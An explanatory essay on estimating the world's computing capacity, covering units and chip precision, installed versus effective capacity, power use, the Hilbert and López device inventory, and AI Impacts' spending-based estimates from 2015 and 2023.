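# How much computing capacity the world has, and whether it could all run at once

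## What does "the world's computing capacity" mean?

The world's computing capacity is the combined speed all existing computers could reach if they all ran at full speed, usually given in operations per second. It includes phones, laptops, games consoles, company servers, supercomputers and the data centres full of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers can't measure it directly, so they estimate it, sometimes by counting devices and multiplying by their speeds, and sometimes by dividing the world's spending on hardware by the price of a unit of speed. For AI chips, they can add up sales, because a few companies design most of them.

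Most of this capacity is idle at any given moment. Phones sit unused in pockets, office computers wait for input, and even busy chips spend part of their time waiting for data. So the world's computers have never all run at full capacity at once. Whether they could depends largely on electricity, and a mistake with units alone can put the answer off by a factor of ten or more.

### Rates and amounts

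A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in its own version of scientific notation. A count of FLOP is an amount, like kilometres. FLOPS, with a final S, means floating-point operations per second, which is a rate, like kilometres per hour. For example, Google's training of PaLM, a language model from 2022, took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days, a figure that the research group AI Impacts uses in its own estimates. Sixty-four days is about 5.5 million seconds, so the average rate was about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

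Large amounts of computing are described with the prefixes tera (10¹², or a trillion), peta (10¹⁵), exa (10¹⁸) and zetta (10²¹), each a thousand times the one before. People in computing sometimes use the same prefixes for nearby powers of two, but NIST, the American standards agency, reserves them for powers of ten. For example, PaLM's training ran at a little under half an exaFLOPS.

Older estimates use another unit, instructions per second (IPS), or millions of them (MIPS). An instruction is any single step a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or fetching one from memory. The best-known inventory of the world's computers, which covers 1986 to 2007, is in MIPS. There is no fixed rate for converting MIPS to FLOPS, because one instruction on a modern chip can perform many floating-point operations at once. People who convert between them usually do so one for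 one, which is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

Vipul Naik's 2014 research notes begin their scale of computing speeds with a pocket calculator, which at 10 FLOPS returns an answer in a tenth of a second, fast enough for most people. A recent high-end phone has a small AI processor rated at tens of trillions of operations per second. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) guessed that his own machines total about 100 trillion operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2014, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 34 petaFLOPS. In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that its hardware is equivalent to 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 2.9 zettaFLOPS, or very roughly a hundred million phones.

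Dividing Colossus 2's speed by Tianhe-2's gives about 86,000. That ratio is close to meaningless, because the two figures count different kinds of operation.

### Why one chip has several speeds

A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits (zeros and ones), and the number of bits is called the precision. More bits represent the number more exactly, but they give the chip more data to move and more work to do for each operation. For decades this hardly mattered to anyone comparing machines, because a FLOP meant an operation on 64-bit numbers. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how that changed when designers "chopped up the floats" to save power, as it became harder to make chips faster and cooler. Tianhe-2's 34 petaFLOPS can't be compared directly with Colossus 2's 2.9 zettaFLOPS, because the first figure counts 64-bit operations and the second counts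 8-bit ones.

The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a separate rating for each precision. These are the figures from the data sheet that NVIDIA published in 2023, in trillions of operations per second:

| Bits per number | Circuits doing the work | Rated speed | Advertised speed "with sparsity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | general | 34 | – |
| 32 | general | 67 | – |
| 16 | matrix | about 990 | 1,979 |
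| 8 | matrix | 1,979 | 3,958 |

Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, except between 32 and 16, where the rating jumps about fifteenfold, mostly because the 16-bit and 8-bit ratings are for separate circuits. Nvidia calls these circuits Tensor Cores, and they only multiply and add matrices (blocks of numbers). On the chip's general circuits, going from 32 to 16 bits doubles the speed as usual, from 60 trillion to 120 trillion operations per second in the preliminary figures that NVIDIA (2022) gave when it announced the chip. The high ratings are fair for AI, which consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but a program that does other kinds of arithmetic runs much more slowly on the same chip.

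The last column can mislead because its ratings assume sparsity, which means that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern, so the chip can skip them. The doubled speed counts the skipped work as though the chip had done it. Nvidia prints the doubled figures in the main table of the data sheet and explains in a footnote that the figures without sparsity are half as large. A reader who misses the footnote can therefore be off by a factor of two. Within a single chip, the sparse 8-bit rating is sixty times the 32-bit rating.

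Forecasters deal with this by using one convention throughout. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts hardware in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations, without sparsity, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch chose 8 bits because the major AI laboratories now widely use it to train and run models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI machines, uses 16-bit operations instead. Both choices are valid, but their totals for the same hardware differ by a factor of about two, so any total for the whole world should state its precision. If the chips in Colossus 2 kept the H100's proportions, the site would have 2.9 zettaFLOPS at 8 bits, about 1.5 at 16 bits and only 0.1 at 32 bits.

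All of these are also theoretical ratings. Epoch calls them an imperfect proxy for what chips achieve in practice, where a processor may have to wait for memory or for other processors.

### Installed, gross and net

Even with the units settled, "capacity" can mean three quantities. Installed capacity is what all the hardware could compute if it ran all the time at its rated speed. Gross effective capacity is installed capacity multiplied by the share of time the machines are in use. Net effective capacity is the computation actually done, which excludes time when a machine is in use but its processor is mostly idle.

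Suppose the world contained four machines (the numbers are invented, and speeds are in trillions of operations per second):

| Machine | Rated speed | Hours in use per day | Gross, averaged over the day | Share of rated speed reached while in use | Net, averaged over the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Laptop | 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Games console | 12 | 2 | 1.0 | 70% | 0.70 |
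| Office server | 6 | 12 | 3.0 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Total | 24 | | 6.0 | | 1.20 |

This world has an installed capacity of 24, a gross effective capacity of 6 and a net effective capacity of 1.2. Its utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is therefore 25% measured by time and 5% measured by operations. Without knowing which was measured, a reader could misjudge utilisation by a factor of five. The ranking of the machines also depends on the measure. The console makes up half of the installed capacity and a sixth of the gross effective capacity, but it does more than half of the actual computing because people switch it on only for demanding work.

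These terms come from *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), by Hilbert and López, who also made the 1986–2007 inventory. The paper illustrates the distinction with four households that pay for internet connections of 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second, an installed capacity of 10. The average falls to 0.5 when counting only the hours that the households say they spend online, and to 0.3 when counting only the time that data is moving, since a person reading an email is online but sends and receives nothing.

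The gap is wider for the real internet. Hilbert and López calculated that if every subscription in 2007 had run at its promised speed around the clock, the network would have had to carry 13.6 zettabytes that year. At the 1.6 hours of use a day that people reported, the figure falls to 907 exabytes. The main lines of the network carried about 68 exabytes, or 0.5% of the 13.6 zettabytes. The average subscriber used the full connection for less than ten minutes a day.

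Hilbert and López add that a telephone or data network would collapse if all its customers demanded their full share at the same moment, as mobile networks tend to do on New Year's Eve. Companies sell far more capacity than they can deliver at once, which works because customers use it at different times. Computers mostly do not share processors in this way, so a laptop in Lagos can run at full speed without slowing one in Oslo. But they do share power stations and grids, which may be overloaded if all the computers run at full speed at once.

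### Power and energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy, and a watt-hour is the amount of energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. An H100 that draws 700 watts uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour and about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous running. Watts and watt-hours are easy to confuse at large scale because they take the same prefixes. Naik estimated that all the world's computing uses something like 1 petawatt-hour of energy a year, which is an average draw of about 114 gigawatts over the year's 8,760 hours. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at about 11 gigawatts.

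Rated power, or nameplate power, is the most that a chip, machine or site is designed to draw, as distinct from what it actually draws. The H100's rated power is 700 watts. A chip also needs a server with memory, ordinary processors and network links, and the server needs a building with cooling and electrical equipment that loses some power as heat. The power used by all of this is called facility overhead. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips. Some sources give a lower overhead of 20% to 50% because they count only cooling and the rest of the building, and measure it against the power of all the computing equipment, including servers and networking.

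The load factor is the average power drawn divided by the maximum that could be drawn. Epoch puts it at 60% to 80% for large AI data centres, because of idle time and maintenance. In a site with 1,000 H100s, the chips have a rated power of 0.7 megawatts, and the whole site needs about 1.4 megawatts. At a load factor of 70%, the site draws about 1 megawatt on average and uses about 8.6 gigawatt-hours a year. Multiplying the chips' rated power by the hours in a year gives 6.1 gigawatt-hours, which is too low. Including the overhead but not the load factor gives 12.3 gigawatt-hours, which is too high.

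Load factor also differs from utilisation. A chip waiting for data still draws power, often a good deal of it, so a site with a load factor of 70% may be doing far less than 70% of the arithmetic it could do. For the same reason, doing ten times as much computation need not use ten times as much electricity.

### The remark from 2014

Naik wrote the notes under contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *The world’s distribution of computation (initial findings)*, the post that presented them, lists MIRI's reasons for commissioning the work. MIRI wanted to know how fast a government or a large company could expand its computing for a push towards human-level AI, and how much computing a worried government could restrict. It also asked how much extra computing would be "immediately" available to a government, or to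 whoever controlled a large network of hijacked computers, by running existing machines near 100% of capacity.

Naik guessed that the world's computers could do about a hundred times as much as they were doing, and added that this "would entail prohibitive energy costs and not be sustainable". He gave no calculation, and the notes carry a warning that nobody had vetted them. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which is about how many human minds the world's hardware could run, quotes his remark in full in a footnote.

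People who forecast AI still need an answer. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock of AI computing would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but that stock matters only to the extent that someone can run it. Idle machines are no reserve if Naik was right, but if he was wrong, they could supply a great deal of computing without anyone building a new chip. Energy planners need an answer too, because they have to decide whether to build power stations and lines for the equipment's rated power or for the smaller amount it usually draws. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that a single leading AI system could need 9 gigawatts by 2030.

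Naik did not say whether "prohibitive" meant that the electricity would cost the machines' owners more than the extra computing is worth to them, or that the power would not be available at any price. The evidence for each is quite different.

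## What did a count of the world's devices find?

Naik based his 2014 estimate on Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's computers from 1986 to 2007. They found that total computing capacity grew about 270,000-fold over those 21 years. By 2007, machines most people would call computers made up 3% of that capacity. Most of the rest was in graphics chips, which were then used mainly to draw images on screens.

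### How the count works

For each type of device, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices in the world by the speed of one device, then added up the results:

installed capacity = (number of PCs × speed of a PC) + (number of phones × speed of a phone) + …

The hard part of such a count is finding the data. The inventory covers storage and communication as well as computation, and about 300 of its sources concern computation. Hilbert and López used the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, for supercomputers, and collections of speed tests going back decades for personal computers. Because old and new machines differ greatly in speed, Hilbert and López also divided the types of device into subtypes. *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by…* (Hilbert, 2014) counts 66 of these subtypes for computation.

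The inventory has two halves. General-purpose computers are those whose user decides what to do with them, and they come in six families: personal computers (including laptops), servers and mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do one kind of task inside some other machine. Hilbert and López counted three groups of these:

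- Digital signal processors convert between analogue and digital signals, for example in CD players and modems.
- Microcontrollers run appliances and other equipment, from microwave ovens to cars.
- Graphics processing units (GPUs) control what appears on a monitor.

A single machine can appear in both halves. A desktop PC's main processor counts as general-purpose, and its graphics card counts as application-specific.

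The inventory calculates total capacity from the number of machines and their speeds. In 2007, all general-purpose computers together had a capacity of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ IPS, and personal computers had 66% of that, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. If there were a billion PCs (a round figure for illustration, not one from the inventory), the average PC ran at about 4,200 MIPS. If Hilbert and López had counted 20% too many PCs, their general-purpose total would be about 13% too high, but the total for all computers would be off by less than half a percent. Counting 20% too many graphics chips would raise the total for all computers by at least 10%.

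### What it found

The totals below are for installed capacity. Hilbert and López give the general-purpose share only for the first and last years. The figures for the two middle years follow from growth rates that Hilbert published later.

| Year | All computers (IPS) | Growth since previous row | General-purpose computers (IPS) | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | – | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 41% |
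| 1993 | 2.25 × 10¹⁶ | 31 times | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | about 20% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 80 times | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | about 16% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10²⁰ | 109 times | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

General-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%, while the world economy grew by about 6% a year. General-purpose capacity per person rose from about 60,000 instructions per second in 1986 to nearly a billion in 2007.

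The general-purpose share of computing capacity halved between 1986 and 1993, stayed fairly steady for the rest of the 1990s and then fell sharply. Microcontrollers supplied most of the world's capacity until the mid-1990s, when graphics chips overtook them. Hilbert and López conclude that computers have more capacity to process information among themselves, through embedded chips, than people have on the machines they operate. That description fits graphics cards poorly, because a graphics card is usually used by the person looking at the screen.

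These figures revise an earlier estimate. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) put growth in general-purpose computing capacity at 58% a year, and in 2012 they raised the estimate to 61%. Over 21 years, the difference raises total growth by a factor of about 1.5.

In 2007, personal computers had 66% of the capacity in the general-purpose half, games consoles 25%, phones and handheld organisers 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, supercomputers about 0.3% and pocket calculators 0.03%. Naik swaps the last two figures, but that can't be right. Supercomputers run nearly all the time, while general-purpose computers as a whole were in use for only 6–9% of their capacity, so supercomputers' share of the computing actually done should be 11 to 17 times their share of capacity. A 0.3% share of capacity gives 3% to 5%, which fits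 the 4% that Hilbert and López report, while 0.03% gives half a percent at most.

In 2007, PCs and game consoles, mostly in homes and offices, held more than 90% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity. Data centres held very little. Anyone who wanted to use the world's idle computers would have had to reach hundreds of millions of separate owners.

Naik also seems to have misread the main figure. In his notes, he describes 6.4 × 10¹⁸ as the number of computations "actually done" per second, but López and Hilbert (2012) state in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* that they measured the maximum installed capacity for computation. Naik's range for the computing being done in 2014 starts at 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about what 6.4 × 10¹⁸ becomes at the low end of the growth he assumed, so he may well have carried the mistake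 into that range. If so, multiplying it by a hundred to get "full capacity" counts the idle time twice, because installed capacity already includes it.

### More devices or faster ones?

Capacity can grow because people buy more machines or because the machines get faster. Hilbert separated the two by writing each year's growth as a product. If the number of devices grows by 8% and the average speed by 49%, capacity grows by a factor of 1.08 × 1.49, or about 1.61, which is the 61% a year in the inventory. His results, in percent a year, were:

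| | 1986–93 | 1993–2000 | 2000–07 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose: more devices | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| General-purpose: faster devices | 36 | 70 | 42 | 49 |
| General-purpose: capacity | 47 | 82 | 56 | 61 |
| Application-specific: more devices | 16 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Application-specific: faster devices | 47 | 63 | 81 | 63 |
| Application-specific: capacity | 70 | 87 | 101 | 86 |

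Over the whole period the number of general-purpose machines rose about fivefold, while their average speed rose more than 4,000-fold. Application-specific chips became about 16 times as numerous and nearly 30,000 times as fast. (At one point the paper's text gives 61% and 86% as growth in the number of devices. The table shows that they are growth in capacity.)

General-purpose machines improved fastest between 1993 and 2000. Naik noticed that their capacity growth peaked around 1998 and wondered whether the dot-com boom was the cause. Application-specific chips improved faster in each period than in the one before, which Hilbert attributes mainly to graphics chips.

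"Faster" here means a higher average speed, and an average can rise without any single product improving. Pocket calculators were already common in 1986, and each counts as one general-purpose device, just as a PC does. When someone replaces a calculator with a PC, most of the effect is counted as better hardware. Hilbert's storage figures show the reverse. The average hardware capacity of a storage device fell by about 7% a year between 2000 and 2007, even though digital devices were improving by 33% a year, because people were getting rid of video cassettes, which hold a great deal of information. The growth attributed to better hardware therefore partly reflects a change in the mix of devices. Even so, the number of devices rose only fivefold while speed rose several thousandfold, so Hilbert's conclusion that better hardware accounts for most of the growth still holds.

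This matters for electricity use because power draw depends heavily on the number of machines and much less on their speed. If capacity had grown 20,000-fold only because there were more machines, the power needed to run them all at once would have grown by about as much.

### How far to trust the total

The inventory's growth rate for general-purpose computers is fairly close to one from an outside source. The Los Angeles Times' *Calculating the Revolution* cites the *Computer Industry Almanac* of 1993 for an eleven-fold rise in the power of the world's computers, measured in MIPS, over six years. That is 49% a year, against 47% in the inventory between 1986 and 1993. The agreement is encouraging, although the two counts may share some sales figures.

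AI Impacts checked the whole 2007 total by estimating the value of the hardware. At about half a cent per MIPS, it would have been worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of gross world product, which is believable. But the check applies one price to every kind of device, and graphics chips gave far more speed for the money than PCs did. AI Impacts also acknowledged that Hilbert and López may have overestimated.

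The estimate for application-specific devices is much less certain, and it makes up 97% of the 2007 total. Hilbert and López describe their sample of these devices as limited. They point out that a full inventory would strictly include every dice cup and roulette wheel, since these are application-specific random number generators. More seriously, they left out simple logic gates and other semiconductors. They counted three large groups of devices, which was enough to show that specialised computers had more capacity than general-purpose ones and that the gap was growing, but the total is incomplete as a measure of all computing capacity.

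The unit of measurement is a bigger problem. For ordinary computers, Hilbert and López used scores on Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program from the 1980s that does whole-number arithmetic and moves text around. A Dhrystone score in MIPS compares a machine with the VAX 11/780, a 1977 minicomputer that engineers treated as a 1-MIPS machine. A 4,200-MIPS PC therefore runs Dhrystone 4,200 times as fast as the VAX did, however many instructions it carries out per second. Hilbert and López acknowledge that MIPS favours some designs over others, since the score depends on the processor's architecture and on how fast data gets in and out. They chose it because records in MIPS were plentiful for the 1980s and 1990s. The main alternative, the SPEC tests, changed every few years, so SPEC scores from different years can't be compared.

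Hilbert and López converted the FLOPS ratings of graphics chips and supercomputers into MIPS. Graphics chips are the largest item in the inventory, but they are also the item that MIPS fits worst. Their FLOPS rating is normally a theoretical peak for many simple operations done side by side, whereas a Dhrystone score comes from running a program that does one thing after another.

If the translation made the application-specific total for 2007 ten times too high, the correct world total would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ IPS instead of 1.96 × 10²⁰, and the general-purpose share would be about 25% instead of 3%. The 1986 figure dates from before graphics chips mattered much. If it stayed the same, application-specific capacity would have grown by about 66% a year instead of 86%, which is still faster than the 61% for general-purpose machines. What Hilbert and López wanted to show would therefore still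 hold, but the world total, which later estimates of computing capacity have used, would be about eight times too high.

The total also doesn't measure how much capacity anyone could redirect to a new task, which is what MIRI had asked Naik about. The microcontroller in a washing machine can't help to train an AI system. Naik made this point about specialised chips generally, and on that view only the 6.4 × 10¹⁸ of general-purpose capacity counts, about a thirtieth of the whole. But graphics chips are neither fully specialised nor fully general-purpose. Hilbert and López noted that the chips' highly parallel design already made them better than ordinary processors for a range of complex algorithms. In 2007, the last year in the series, Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of arithmetic. So some of the capacity that the inventory counts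 as specialised was becoming available for general use.

The inventory understates progress because it measures only hardware, and programs also improved. A 1-MIPS machine in 2007 could do things that a 1-MIPS machine in 1986 could not, because programmers had found better algorithms. Hilbert and López estimate that an algorithm that runs twice as fast is worth about a year and a half of hardware progress. They could not include these gains, since there are no statistics on which algorithms each kind of device ran, how often and in which years.

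### After 2007

Hilbert and López stopped at 2007 because it was the last year for which they could get reliable global statistics. Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* later extended the storage and communication figures to 2014, and the project's website lists a more recent update for telecommunications. Neither extends the computation figures.

*Long-run electricity consumption in computing*, a more recent study by other researchers, estimates that the number of computing devices grew from about 30,000 in 1975 to close to 8 billion in 2022, and finds that smartphones are now the most widely owned kind. It also estimates how much information each type of device computed, but this measures use, so it doesn't continue a series on installed capacity.

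The 2007 split is out of date. Phones had 6% of general-purpose capacity in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale. Servers had 3%, and the inventory has no category for the chips that Nvidia now sells by the million to AI companies. In late 2026 the Colossus 2 data centre alone has about 15 times the inventory's 2007 total for the world, counting 8-bit operations. It has about half the 2007 total if we count 32-bit operations, which are closer to what a graphics chip did in 2007.

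## What does spending on hardware say about the total?

Hilbert and López's count of devices stops at 2007. Estimates for later years either extend the trend in that count or divide what the world spends on hardware by the price of a unit of speed. Naik extended the trend and guessed in February 2014 that the world's computers were performing 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPS and could perform 10²² to 10²⁴ at full capacity. AI Impacts looked at what that much hardware would cost and concluded that the world could not have paid for it.

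### How Naik got his range

Naik didn't show his working, but the inventory's figures reproduce both ends of his lower range. The low end matches the 2007 capacity of general-purpose computers multiplied by 15, the least growth he expected by 2014. The high end is close to the inventory's total for all computers after seven years of growth at 83% a year, the rate he quoted for specialised chips, which gives about 1.3 × 10²². He treated MIPS and FLOPS as equal, but noted that the calculation still needed a rule for converting MIPS into FLOPS.

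Naik multiplied the lower range by a hundred to get the higher one. His notes cite two figures for the share of their capacity that computers use. The futurist Ray Kurzweil puts it at 0.1–1% for home computers, and Hilbert and López put it at 6–9%. Multiplying by a hundred matches the top of Kurzweil's range, while 6–9% would give a multiplier of 11 to 17. Neither multiplier was needed, because the inventory's figures already include idle time. Without one, Naik's method gives an installed world capacity of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPS in 2014.

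### Could the world have afforded it?

AI Impacts objects to Naik's estimate of full capacity because of what the hardware would cost. In April 2015, the cheapest hardware it could find cost about $3 per billion FLOPS. It assumed that hardware lasts about three years, so keeping a billion FLOPS in existence costs about $1 a year. At that rate, Naik's low figure, 10²² FLOPS, would cost $10 trillion a year. That is about 13% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which was about $80 trillion. The high figure, 10²⁴ FLOPS, would cost about 1,300% of gross world product.

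Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2016) described the same problem in terms of wealth. She tripled Naik's figures to allow for two more years of growth. At $3 per billion FLOPS, that much hardware would have been worth between 40% and 4,000% of everything people owned.

Naik's range would be easier to defend if most computing happened in huge projects that get their hardware unusually cheaply. Grace didn't think this was the case, because Titan, a supercomputer built from ordinary processors and graphics chips, was no cheaper per FLOPS than its parts. The range would also be easier to defend if hardware lasted much longer than three years, since the world would then have to buy less of it each year. AI Impacts replied that this makes little difference if capacity grows as fast as Naik supposed. At 86% growth a year, machines more than three years old would hold only about 15% of all the capacity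 ever built.

The objection works against the range that Naik multiplied by a hundred, but it is much weaker against his original range of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPS. The same calculation for that range gives 0.13% to 13% of gross world product, and only the top of this is hard to believe.

### AI Impacts' own estimate

AI Impacts then used spending to make an estimate of its own, for the end of 2015:

1. The world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015.
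2. At $3 per billion FLOPS, that buys 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPS.
3. Hardware lasts three years, so multiply by three to include what people bought in 2013 and 2014. This gives 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹.
4. People probably bought less in the earlier years, and much of what they bought was not the cheapest hardware. Both points lower the total. On the other hand, hardware may last longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen a little by early 2016. AI Impacts guessed that the true figure was lower on balance, by less than a factor of four, and widened the range to 7.5 × 10¹⁹ to 1.5 × 10²¹.
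5. The inventory had already found 2 × 10²⁰ IPS in 2007, and the world's stock of computers is unlikely to have shrunk. So AI Impacts raised the bottom of the range to 2 × 10²⁰.

The result was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS, or 2% to 15% of Naik's lowest figure for full capacity. The low end is the 2007 inventory's figure reused for a later year, not an estimate from spending.

AI Impacts also noted that its estimate puts hardware spending at 0.3% to 1.9% of gross world product, which it considered plausible. This doesn't support the estimate, because those percentages are the $300–1,500 billion it started with, expressed as a share of gross world product.

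### Why did growth seem to stop?

This estimate fits poorly with earlier growth. If the world had 2 × 10²⁰ in 2007 and at most 1.5 × 10²¹ in 2015, capacity grew by at most 25% a year, and possibly not at all. (AI Impacts spread the growth over nine years. Over eight years, the maximum is 29%.) In the previous two decades, general-purpose capacity had grown by 61% a year and specialised capacity by 86%. At 86%, capacity would have reached about 2.8 × 10²² by 2015, which is 19 to 140 times AI Impacts' estimate.

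AI Impacts was surprised by this and suggested two causes: prices had stopped falling so quickly, or people had cut back on hardware. There is some evidence for both. In a later study of graphics chips, AI Impacts found that the cost of a given speed was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. This means a dollar bought 15% to 26% more speed each year, down from 78%. Figures from the research firm Gartner (2016) show that spending on devices fell by 5.8% in 2015, while spending on data centre equipment rose by 1.8%. If spending is flat, capacity grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, so growth of 25% or less is roughly what we would expect from these figures.

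Epoch AI later assembled a larger dataset of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, and found somewhat faster progress. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of about 33% a year. If spending stayed flat, eight years of growth at that rate would raise 2 × 10²⁰ to about 2 × 10²¹, just above the top of AI Impacts' range.

The 2007 starting total could also be about eight times too high, because MIPS is a poor measure of graphics chips. In that case, AI Impacts would have had no reason to raise the bottom of its range in step 5, and growth from 2007 to 2015 would have been 15% to 67% a year. Growth of 67% would be no slowdown for general-purpose machines and only a moderate one for specialised chips.

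### How good was the $3 price?

The price is the weakest number in the argument. AI Impacts took the price of the cheapest hardware it could find, a graphics chip paired with an ordinary processor, and applied it to every dollar the world spent, though most of those dollars bought something else. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) lists the cheapest ordinary processors at $11 per billion FLOPS and computing rented over the internet at about $160. The processor prices leave out the rest of the machine, and one complete server cost 36% more than its processors.

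This kind of error is smaller for AI chips, but it still exists. In late 2025, Google's best-value chip gave 2.6 times as much speed per dollar as the average AI chip sold, according to Epoch AI. That figure uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners for the chip, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

So the price was too low for most of what people bought, but it also seems to have been too high for the graphics chips themselves. When AI Impacts looked again with more data, prices appeared to have been under $1 since 2008, and it admitted that "something confusing has happened with these sources of data." Its *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), a page it kept updating, gives $0.03 to $3 for November 2017. AI Impacts now thought its 2015 figure was 10 to 100 times too high, and it blamed error and noise because it did not believe hardware had improved nearly that much in two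 years.

The prices probably differ partly because they measure different things. The $3 figure is based on measured speed, mostly on 64-bit matrix arithmetic, and includes the price of the ordinary processor. The cheapest 2017 prices are for the graphics chip alone, at its rated speed in 32-bit operations. For rated 64-bit speed, the 2017 price was $0.30 to $0.80. AI Impacts understood rated speeds to be from slightly optimistic to ten times too high. Overstated speeds could explain most or all of the gap between $3 and $0.30–0.80, although AI Impacts never settled the question.

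Everything in the argument moves with the price. The table repeats AI Impacts' sum with Gartner's figures for 2015 spending, $396 billion without phones and printers and $823 billion with them, and a three-year life:

| Price per billion FLOPS | Hardware it describes | World total, 2015 (FLOPS) | Yearly cost of 10²² FLOPS, as share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | cheapest ordinary processors, measured speed | 1.1–2.2 × 10²⁰ | 46% |
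| $3 | cheapest graphics chip with processor, measured speed | 4.0–8.2 × 10²⁰ | 13% |
| $0.30 | graphics chips, 32-bit rated speed, dear end | 4.0–8.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3% |
| $0.03 | graphics chips, 32-bit rated speed, cheap end | 4.0–8.2 × 10²² | 0.13% |

At $0.30 or less, the low end of Naik's full-capacity range is affordable, so the objection to it fails. The high end, 10²⁴ FLOPS, would still cost 13% of gross world product at the lowest price in the table. The last two rows can't be right for the world as a whole, because phones and office PCs cost more per FLOPS than graphics chips. The true total for 2015 is probably between the first row and the third, which differ by a factor of about 75. That range is much wider than the one AI Impacts published.

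### Spending figures and units

The spending figures are also poor, but they matter less. AI Impacts took most of them from Statista, a data company, which gave $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. Spending can't have more than doubled in a year, so the two figures must cover different things. For 2009, AI Impacts found one figure of $193 billion and another of about $320 billion. It couldn't choose between them, so it used a range wide enough to include nearly all the figures.

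Gartner's categories explain some of the confusion. Its $653 billion for devices in 2015 covers PCs, tablets, phones and printers. Gartner (2015) had forecast $226 billion that year for PCs and tablets, so about two-thirds of the money went on phones and printers. Printers add almost nothing to the world's computing capacity. Phones add some, but much of their price pays for the screen, battery, camera and radio. Including phones changes the total by a factor of two.

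AI Impacts also treated instructions as FLOPS when it compared its figure with the 2007 inventory. One of its footnotes allows a rough check of that conversion. The Intel Core i5-4430, an ordinary desktop processor, appears in one set of data at what works out to about 29,000 MIPS, and it reached 15.7 billion FLOPS on a matrix test. That is nearly two instructions for each floating-point operation, so the one-for-one conversion is off by only about a factor of two for this chip. But the check covers just one processor, and it doesn't cover the graphics chips that supplied most of the 2007 total.

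AI Impacts has since put a warning at the top of its 2015 page, saying that the page is out of date and that its contents "may have been inaccurate in 2015" because of new information that AI Impacts hasn't incorporated. AI Impacts now refers readers to a newer estimate, which covers fewer kinds of chip.

### The 2023 estimate

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) covers graphics chips and Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), but not ordinary processors. This avoids the worst problem with the 2015 method, because the price and the spending now refer to roughly the same products. For each year since 2010, AI Impacts multiplied the world's spending on graphics chips by the computing speed a dollar bought that year and by the share of that year's chips that probably still work, then added up the results.

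It did this three times, with different assumptions:

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on graphics chips | exponential growth before 2017; flat from 2022 to 2023 | slow growth before 2017, fast growth after | flat from 2010 to 2017; exponential growth into 2023 |
| Speed per dollar | trend for chips used in machine learning | trend for all chips | trend for the best-value chips |
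| Average life | 3 years | 6 years | every chip since 2010 still works |
| Graphics chips (32-bit FLOPS) | 1.40 × 10²¹ | 3.95 × 10²¹ | 7.71 × 10²¹ |
| TPUs (16-bit FLOPS) | 0.009 × 10²¹ | 0.029 × 10²¹ | 0.063 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 1.41 × 10²¹ | 3.98 × 10²¹ | 7.77 × 10²¹ |

The low column uses pessimistic assumptions throughout and the high column uses optimistic ones, so the true total is more likely to be near the middle than the width of the range suggests. That only holds if the spending figures are sound, and AI Impacts says it can't tell whether they are. The figures come from consulting firms whose full reports are behind a paywall. One firm's sample pages count the graphics circuits built into other products, including Apple's devices. If the other firms do the same, AI Impacts has converted spending on the graphics in an iPhone at the price of a separate graphics card. If they don't,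 the total leaves those devices out and may be far too low.

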